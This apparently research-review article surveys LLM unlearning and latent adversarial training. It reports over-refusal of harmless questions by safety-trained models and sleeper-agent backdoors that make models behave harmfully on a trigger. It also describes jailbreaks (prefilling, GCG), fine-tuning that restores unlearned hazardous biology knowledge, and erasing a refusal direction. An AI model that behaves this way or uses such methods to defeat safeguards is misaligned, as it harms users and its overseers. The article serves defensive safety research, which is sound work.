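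The relearning advantage depends on this one task. When the researchers changed the sport of every basketball player, for example, retraining on half of them naturally led the model to say "basketball" for the rest. On CounterFact, a collection of more varied facts, retraining restored almost nothing, whichever parts of the model they had edited. That could mean the edits had removed the facts, or that relearning some facts does little to bring back unrelated ones. An athlete's sport is also much narrower knowledge than a subject such as virology, for which there may be no small set of layers to find.

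### Attacking weights and activations

Ewart's other paper on the subject tested a wider range of unlearning methods and attacks. Che and colleagues applied eight methods to Llama-3-8B-Instruct and saved each model at eight points in training. They also tested one model released by other researchers, for a total of 65. The unlearning target was WMDP-Bio, a set of four-option questions used as a proxy for knowledge useful in making biological weapons.

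They attacked every model in 11 ways. Five attacks search for effective prompts. The other six tamper with the model itself by disturbing its activations, removing some of its weights or fine-tuning it. These are the results for the original model and four of the methods, at the point in training where each method scored best:

| Model | Accuracy before attack (%) | After best prompting attack (%) | After best tampering attack (%) | Conversation score (out of 10) |
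| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 70 | 75 | 71 | 7.8 |
| RMU | 26 | 34 | 57 | 6.8 |
| Representation rerouting | 26 | 28 | 66 | 7.6 |
| ELM | 24 | 38 | 71 | 7.6 |
| TAR | 28 | 29 | 36 | 1.2 |

Representation rerouting, which turns activations on the unwanted text away from their original direction, is the clearest example of a method that leaves behind knowledge prompting can miss. It lowered accuracy by 44 of the 45 points that separated the original model from random guessing, and lowered general ability by about one point. Che and colleagues therefore gave it an unlearning score of (44 − 1) / 45, or 0.96 out of 1. The best prompting attack recovered 2 points, but tampering recovered 40. Tampering raised the original model's accuracy by 1 point, which suggests that the attacks mostly restored knowledge and taught little new.

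Fine-tuning was especially effective. With at most 16 steps and 128 examples per attack, the researchers recovered more than 30 points of accuracy from every method that had kept the model useful. A single step recovered over 25 points from six of the eight methods. TAR (tamper attack resistance), which prepares a model for such attacks during unlearning, was the exception, with only one of nine fine-tuning attacks raising its accuracy by more than 10 points. But the TAR model could barely hold a conversation, so its resistance had little practical value.

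Tampering can also help evaluate models that outsiders can reach only through prompts. On 64 of the 65 models, the better of two fine-tuning attacks recovered at least as much as the best prompting attack. The UK AI Security Institute then supplied a prompting attack that most of the team had not seen, and the pattern held on 60 models. A developer could therefore use fine-tuning to get a cautious estimate of what an undiscovered prompt might reveal. However, the pattern is only empirical, and all 65 models descend from the same Llama 3 model.

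### The evidence in 2025 and 2026

Newer comparisons show that some methods resist relearning better than others. Fan, Wang and colleagues (2027) compared twelve methods in *Large Language Model Unlearning Under the Microscope*. They fine-tuned each unlearned model either on the material it was meant to forget or on unrelated tasks such as school mathematics. NPO (negative preference optimisation), which lowers the probability of the unwanted text relative to the original model, generally held up better than RMU after fine-tuning on the material to be forgotten, but RMU could do better after fine-tuning on unrelated tasks.

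Some additions to these methods helped with both, including sharpness-aware minimisation, which is meant to find weights at which small changes do little to undo the forgetting. TAR was again among the more resistant methods. Adding latent adversarial training to RMU brought no consistent improvement.

Resistance often came with a loss of general ability. The NPO model answered one open-ended question about hazardous biology by repeating a meaningless string. NPO's loss of general ability was much larger on written answers than on multiple choice. TAR also did markedly worse than RMU at following instructions and solving mathematics problems. A model with this kind of damage may fail to give a dangerous answer because it has trouble giving any coherent answer.

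RMU looks better against prompting. Pan and Wang (2026), in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of LLM Unlearning Robustness under Multi-Turn Interaction*, asked Llama 3 models to reconsider their answers without telling them whether they had been right. Accuracy on WMDP-Bio rose from 24.9 to 47.8 per cent for the model trained with NPO, but stayed at about 27 per cent for the one trained with RMU. When told that an answer was wrong, the RMU model changed it only 18 per cent of the time, whereas the original model almost always did.

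Diamant, Glazer and Fetaya (2027) found a similar contrast in *Stress Testing Unlearning Algorithms*, using a wider set of prompting attacks. The strongest attack raised a Llama 3 model's accuracy from 25.0 to 28.1 per cent after RMU, and from 26.1 to 60.1 per cent after SimNPO, a simplified version of NPO. They also wrote 100 harmless questions on closely related biology. The original model answered all of them correctly, but the RMU model answered only 26 per cent correctly, roughly the same as guessing. RMU had evidently suppressed much more biology than intended. Its resistance to prompting also doesn't show that it removed the knowledge, since Che and colleagues restored much of the knowledge in their RMU models by tampering.

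Another approach to unlearning uses sparse autoencoders to find the features linked to a subject and then suppresses them. The developers of one such method, CRISP, check for side effects with general biology questions, which Diamant and colleagues consider too broad to reveal damage to closely related knowledge. Diamant's team did not include CRISP among the five methods it tested.

Shankar, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2026) conclude in their survey, *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense*, that none of the families of methods they reviewed achieves true forgetting, by which they mean a model equivalent to one trained without the unwanted material. That standard is demanding, and Deeb and Roger acknowledge that safety may only require knowledge to be hard enough to recover. But 16 steps of fine-tuning is a small obstacle when a model's weights are public.

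## Can training against internal attacks remove unwanted behaviour?

### The limits of ordinary adversarial training

Adversarial training is the usual way to make a model harder to break. Developers search for inputs that make the model misbehave, train it to respond well to them, and repeat. This tends to fix only the kinds of failure they find, and it can make others worse. In *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*, Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024) found that training an image classifier against small changes to pixels usually made it more vulnerable to other kinds of distortion.

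Backdoors are especially hard to remove because the trigger can be anything, so developers are unlikely to find it by searching. In a 2024 study, Evan Hubinger and colleagues built a "sleeper agent", a model with a backdoor that made it behave harmfully when the prompt indicated that the year was 2024. Adversarial training often failed to remove the backdoor and could even strengthen it.

Searching for bad inputs also takes a lot of computation. An algorithm can brighten a pixel slightly and check whether the model gets worse, but it can't change a word slightly, so attacks on text have to try many substitutions. Activations are numbers, so an attack can change them by any amount.

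### How latent adversarial training works

Latent adversarial training (LAT) applies the attack to the activations. Split the model at some layer into two functions: *f* turns the text *x* into activations, and *g* turns those activations into an output. Normally the model computes *g*(*f*(*x*)). In LAT, an adversary, which is an optimisation algorithm, adds a perturbation δ, so the model computes *g*(*f*(*x*) + δ) instead. The length of δ may not exceed a limit, ε. If *y* is the output the developers want and L is the model's loss on it, the training objective is

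min over weights of Σ max over δ of L(*g*(*f*(*x*) + δ), *y*), with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

Each round of training goes as follows:

1. The model processes the prompt as far as the chosen layer.
2. The adversary repeatedly adjusts δ in the direction that most increases the loss, and shortens it whenever it exceeds ε.
3. With δ held fixed, training adjusts the weights so that the model produces *y* anyway.

Casper and colleagues want the model to behave well on inputs its developers did not foresee, and are not trying to stop somebody who can tamper with its activations. They hope that many different prompts cause a failure through similar activations, so that training against one perturbation also protects against prompts nobody has found. Some perturbed activations could never arise from real text, so part of the training may be wasted.

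Casper and colleagues credit the idea to 2019 forum posts by the AI safety researchers Paul Christiano and Evan Hubinger, and Hubinger called it "relaxed adversarial training". Ewart brought up "RAT", apparently the same idea, in a comment on *red teaming language models via activation engineering*, a post from the summer 2023 MATS cohort. The post's author had subtracted a steering vector, a fixed direction associated with refusal, from Llama-2-7B-chat's activations, which made the model answer some questions it normally refused. Ewart asked why this was preferable to RAT, which might better represent activations that tests miss but that occur in deployment. The author replied that it wasn't necessarily preferable, but might need less compute and a less exact description of the unwanted behaviour.

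Casper and colleagues compared LAT with ordinary adversarial training and with random perturbations. They planted backdoors in several models and then trained the models further on clean data. For image classification, LAT gave the best trade-offs between normal accuracy and robustness. For Llama-2-7B-chat, LAT removed the same backdoors better than adversarial training with one dataset and worse with another. Under some settings, all three methods embedded a backdoor more deeply.

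### Choosing a target for the adversary

The adversary in that study was untargeted, meaning that it only tried to make the good output less likely. Sheshadri and colleagues used a targeted adversary, which tries to produce a particular bad output. Suppose a user asks for bomb-making instructions, and the adversary can choose between two perturbations:

| Activations | Chance of refusal | Chance of instructions | Chance of nonsense |
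| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unchanged | 0.98 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| With perturbation A | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.90 |
| With perturbation B | 0.15 | 0.80 | 0.05 |

An untargeted adversary picks A because it makes refusal least likely, so the model mostly learns to avoid nonsense. A targeted adversary picks B, which teaches the model to refuse even when its internal activations have been altered to make it give instructions. The targeted adversary minimises L(*g*(*f*(*x*) + δ), *ỹ*), where *ỹ* is the bad output, so developers need examples of the behaviour they want to remove.

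A model could meet this training objective by refusing every request, so Sheshadri and colleagues mixed in harmless data without perturbations. For Llama 2, they trained on good answers to ordinary requests. For Llama 3, they penalised changes from the original model's predictions, which seemed to better preserve the abilities of more capable models.

They usually perturbed four evenly spaced layers, each with its own limit on δ, a rule of thumb they reached by experiment after finding that several layers typically worked better than one. They perturbed only the prompt's activations, because the adversary and the model are optimised for different answers.

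### The backdoor experiment

The experiment Ewart led tested whether LAT can remove a backdoor when developers don't know the trigger. It used five Llama-2 models from a competition organised by Javier Rando and colleagues, who had planted a different trigger in each. A model would help with harmful requests when its trigger was in the prompt.

The team assumed only a rough idea of the bad behaviour. They did not collect answers that the models gave when triggered. Instead they used pairs of harmless and harmful answers from a separate Anthropic dataset, and trained with direct preference optimisation (DPO). For a preferred answer *c* and a rejected answer *r*, the DPO loss is

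−log σ(β log [P(*c*) / P₀(*c*)] − β log [P(*r*) / P₀(*r*)])

P is the probability the model now gives an answer, P₀ is the probability the original model gave it, β is a constant, and σ maps any number to one between 0 and 1. The loss falls as the probability of *c* relative to *r* increases compared with the original model.

In the LAT version, the adversary first perturbs the activations at layers 4, 12, 20 and 28 to minimise this loss with *c* and *r* swapped. The model then trains on the normal loss with the perturbations in place. A trigger also works by changing activations, so if the adversary finds a similar change, training against it should weaken the backdoor. Training lasted 1,024 steps and included ordinary DPO on helpful and unhelpful answers.

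To measure the result, the team put the real triggers into prompts and scored the responses with the competition's reward model, a network trained to tell safe responses from unsafe ones. Higher scores mean safer responses. They also repeated the training with approximate triggers that a competition team had reconstructed.

| Trigger | Before training | DPO | DPO with LAT | DPO, approximate trigger | DPO with LAT, approximate trigger |
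| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plant name | −12.1 | −12.7 | 1.6 | −12.7 | 2.4 |
| Random symbols | −12.9 | −8.7 | 2.7 | −4.2 | 3.8 |
| Altered lab name | −7.0 | −1.3 | 2.8 | 0.6 | 3.4 |
| Phrase about apple juice | −4.6 | −4.3 | 0.0 | −4.0 | 0.7 |
| Phrase about global warming | −10.1 | −4.3 | 2.5 | −4.4 | 3.0 |

LAT produced a large improvement on all five models. Sheshadri and colleagues say DPO alone brought little or no improvement, which is a bit harsh, since it raised the score by 4 to 6 points on three models. But DPO left four of the five with clearly negative scores, even when given an approximate trigger.

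DPO with LAT weakened the backdoors but did not fully remove them. Before training, adding the trigger to a prompt lowered a model's score by 8 to 15 points. Afterwards, it lowered the score by 1.1 to 1.7 points on four models and by 3.9 points on the apple juice model, about half of that model's original drop.

The side effects were small. Without the trigger, scores were about the same as after DPO alone or up to half a point lower. Accuracy on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge, was usually less than one percentage point lower than after DPO alone, though it was 2.3 points lower for one model trained with an approximate trigger.

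### Does this solve the sleeper agent problem?

Sheshadri and colleagues say their results suggest that latent adversarial training (LAT) is a solution to the sleeper agent problem. Stephen Casper called these results "about as encouraging as they could be" in *Generalized Adversarial Training and Testing*, a talk he gave shortly before the paper came out.

The experiment supports a narrower claim. It did not use Hubinger's models, and the adversary had plenty of examples of roughly the right behaviour because public datasets cover helping with harmful requests well. If a backdoor made a model put subtle flaws in code, developers would have to suspect this before they could give the adversary a suitable target. An untargeted adversary would avoid this problem, but earlier results on Llama 2 show that it can fail or make a backdoor worse.

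Sheshadri and colleagues also note that they tested only models with fewer than 10 billion parameters, and that the results depended on the dataset, the layers and the size of the perturbation. Tuning is especially hard with backdoors, because developers who don't know the trigger cannot directly check whether their settings worked.

It is also unclear what LAT does to the backdoor. The team hypothesised that it removes the parts of the network responsible for the bad behaviour, and they say their results "support but do not yet confirm" this. The scores show that the triggers lost most of their effect, but they cannot show whether the behaviour is gone or would return after a little fine-tuning.

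### Jailbreaks and unlearning

To defend against jailbreaks, Sheshadri and colleagues combined LAT with refusal training and with adversarial training on embeddings, the vectors that represent tokens as they enter the model. On Llama 3 8B, the most effective attack was prefilling, which supplies the opening words of a harmful answer for the model to continue. It succeeded 48.8 per cent of the time against the original model, 13.5 per cent after refusal training and 6.8 per cent with the full combination. The success rates for PAIR, which uses another model to refine prompts, were 8.9, 14.3 and 3.3 per cent. MMLU accuracy fell from 63.8 to 61.3 per cent.

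On Llama 2, the combination matched or beat R2D2, a method that trains on adversarial text, on all but one measure. It needed over 700 times fewer passes through the model and about 36 times fewer GPU-hours. Not all of this saving is due to LAT, because embedding training without LAT took the same amount of compute and came close on every attack. Prefilling attacks succeeded 4.3 per cent of the time without LAT and 2.9 per cent with it, a difference within the variation between training runs.

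Having a target seemed to matter. Untargeted LAT did about as well as targeted LAT against some attacks on Llama 3, but much worse against prefilling and against GCG, an algorithm that searches for a string of tokens to add to a request. The team also got past their own defence manually, by presenting a dangerous request as a question about school history.

Adding LAT to a variant of the "Who's Harry Potter" unlearning method lowered Familiarity in all five tests, but also lowered the MMLU score by 1.7 points. The team also added LAT to two methods for unlearning hazardous biology and cybersecurity. They then retrained each model up to 20 times on the same two examples. On average, retraining closed 74.7 per cent of the gap between the unlearned and original models when LAT had not been used, and 59.9 per cent when it had.

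Those percentages overstate LAT's protective effect. With or without LAT, the models regained about 16 points of accuracy on average. The LAT models had started lower, so the same gain closed a smaller share of a larger gap. For example, RMU's biology score rose from 31.9 to 50.3 per cent without LAT and from 25.0 to 43.0 per cent with it. LAT deepened the initial unlearning, and the models still scored lower after retraining, but there is little sign that it slowed relearning. Fan and colleagues later found that LAT did not consistently make RMU more robust, which fits with this.

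### Independent tests

Other researchers have since tested LAT models against a wider range of jailbreaks. *MixAT* (2025) counts a request as broken if at least one of seven attacks succeeds, which is closer to what a determined attacker would do. By this measure, the attacks broke 90.0 per cent of requests to the original Llama 3 8B and 40.0 per cent of requests to what appears to be the released LAT model. GCG never succeeded against the LAT model, but human-written jailbreaks succeeded 25.0 per cent of the time and persuasive rephrasings 22.5 per cent. All the rates are multiples of 2.5, which suggests a test set of only about 40 requests.

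The LAT model also refused more harmless requests than the original paper had indicated. Sheshadri and colleagues found that it complied with 99.8 per cent of benign requests written in the style of harmful ones. But *MixAT* reports that the model's score on XSTest, which contains safe questions that sound dangerous, fell from 98.0 to 63.6 per cent.

*MixAT* reports worse results from what seem to be its team's own attempts to reproduce LAT. Attacks succeeded on 67.5 per cent of requests to the retrained Llama 3 model. On Zephyr-7B, which had weaker safeguards to begin with, they succeeded on 97.5 per cent of requests after one version of LAT. Another version cut this to 52.5 per cent but reduced MMLU accuracy from 56.2 to 22.9 per cent, below the 25 per cent expected from guessing. Better settings might have avoided this, but the results support the warning that LAT is hard to tune.

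*MixAT* introduces a method that rephrases harmful requests persuasively and then perturbs their embeddings, so the model trains on realistic text as well as internal attacks. Attacks on models trained this way succeeded for fewer than 20 per cent of requests. However, Llama 3 trained this way scored only 40.0 per cent on XSTest, so some of the extra safety came from refusing harmless questions.

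### What LAT changes inside a model

In *Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal*, Abbas, Petrova and colleagues (2025) looked at how LAT changes the activations behind refusal. They compared three versions of Llama-2-7B-chat: the original, one with adversarial training on embeddings, and one with untargeted LAT at layer 4. For each, they recorded the difference in activations between 100 harmful and 100 harmless instructions, and measured how many directions it took to describe those differences.

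LAT concentrated refusal in fewer directions, although the researchers had expected it to spread refusal over more. Two directions accounted for about 74 per cent of the variation after LAT, compared with 54 per cent in the original model and 49 per cent after embedding training.

Latent adversarial training (LAT) makes refusal easier to find and remove. Abbas and colleagues computed a single refusal direction for each model and erased it from the activations at every layer. The LAT model then refused 16.9 per cent of harmful requests, compared with 20.4 per cent for the original model and 38.1 per cent for the embedding-trained model. The difference between the LAT model and the original could be due to chance, but the LAT model's direction was the most effective at disabling refusal in the other two models.

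So the ability to give harmful answers had survived, and someone with the weights could still switch off refusal. The finding may not apply to targeted LAT, which trains against harmful answers directly and perturbs more layers.

### Methods that build on LAT

Several newer defences change how the perturbation is chosen. Yu, Do and colleagues (2025), in *Robust LLM Safeguarding via Refusal Feature Adversarial Training*, argue that many jailbreaks work by suppressing the same refusal direction. Their method erases that direction during training and teaches the model to refuse anyway, which avoids a compute-intensive search for each prompt.

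*Latent-space adversarial training with post-aware calibration for defending large language models* (2025) adds a calibration step to LAT. On Mistral-7B, it reduced the success rate of the strongest attack from 94.3 to 26.4 per cent.

*Latent Personality Alignment* applies LAT to fewer than 100 statements about personality traits, with no harmful examples, and reports attack success rates comparable to those of methods trained on more than 150,000 examples. If this result holds up, LAT would depend less on the examples of bad behaviour that a targeted adversary requires.

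Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Target-free Latent Safety Alignment*, object to fixed targets for another reason. A targeted adversary pushes the model towards one prepared answer, usually plain compliance, whereas real jailbreaks may draw out role-play, computer code or answers in another language. Their adversary learns several perturbations at an early layer without a target answer, measures the average shift each one causes at a later layer, and maximises the nuclear norm of these shifts. This norm is larger when the shifts are long and point in different directions. For example, two shifts of length 1 have a nuclear norm of 1.41 if identical and 2 if perpendicular.

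Chen and colleagues report that this produces more varied harmful answers during training and better resistance to jailbreaks afterwards. They tested its effect on jailbreaks, excessive refusal and general ability, but not on hidden backdoors.
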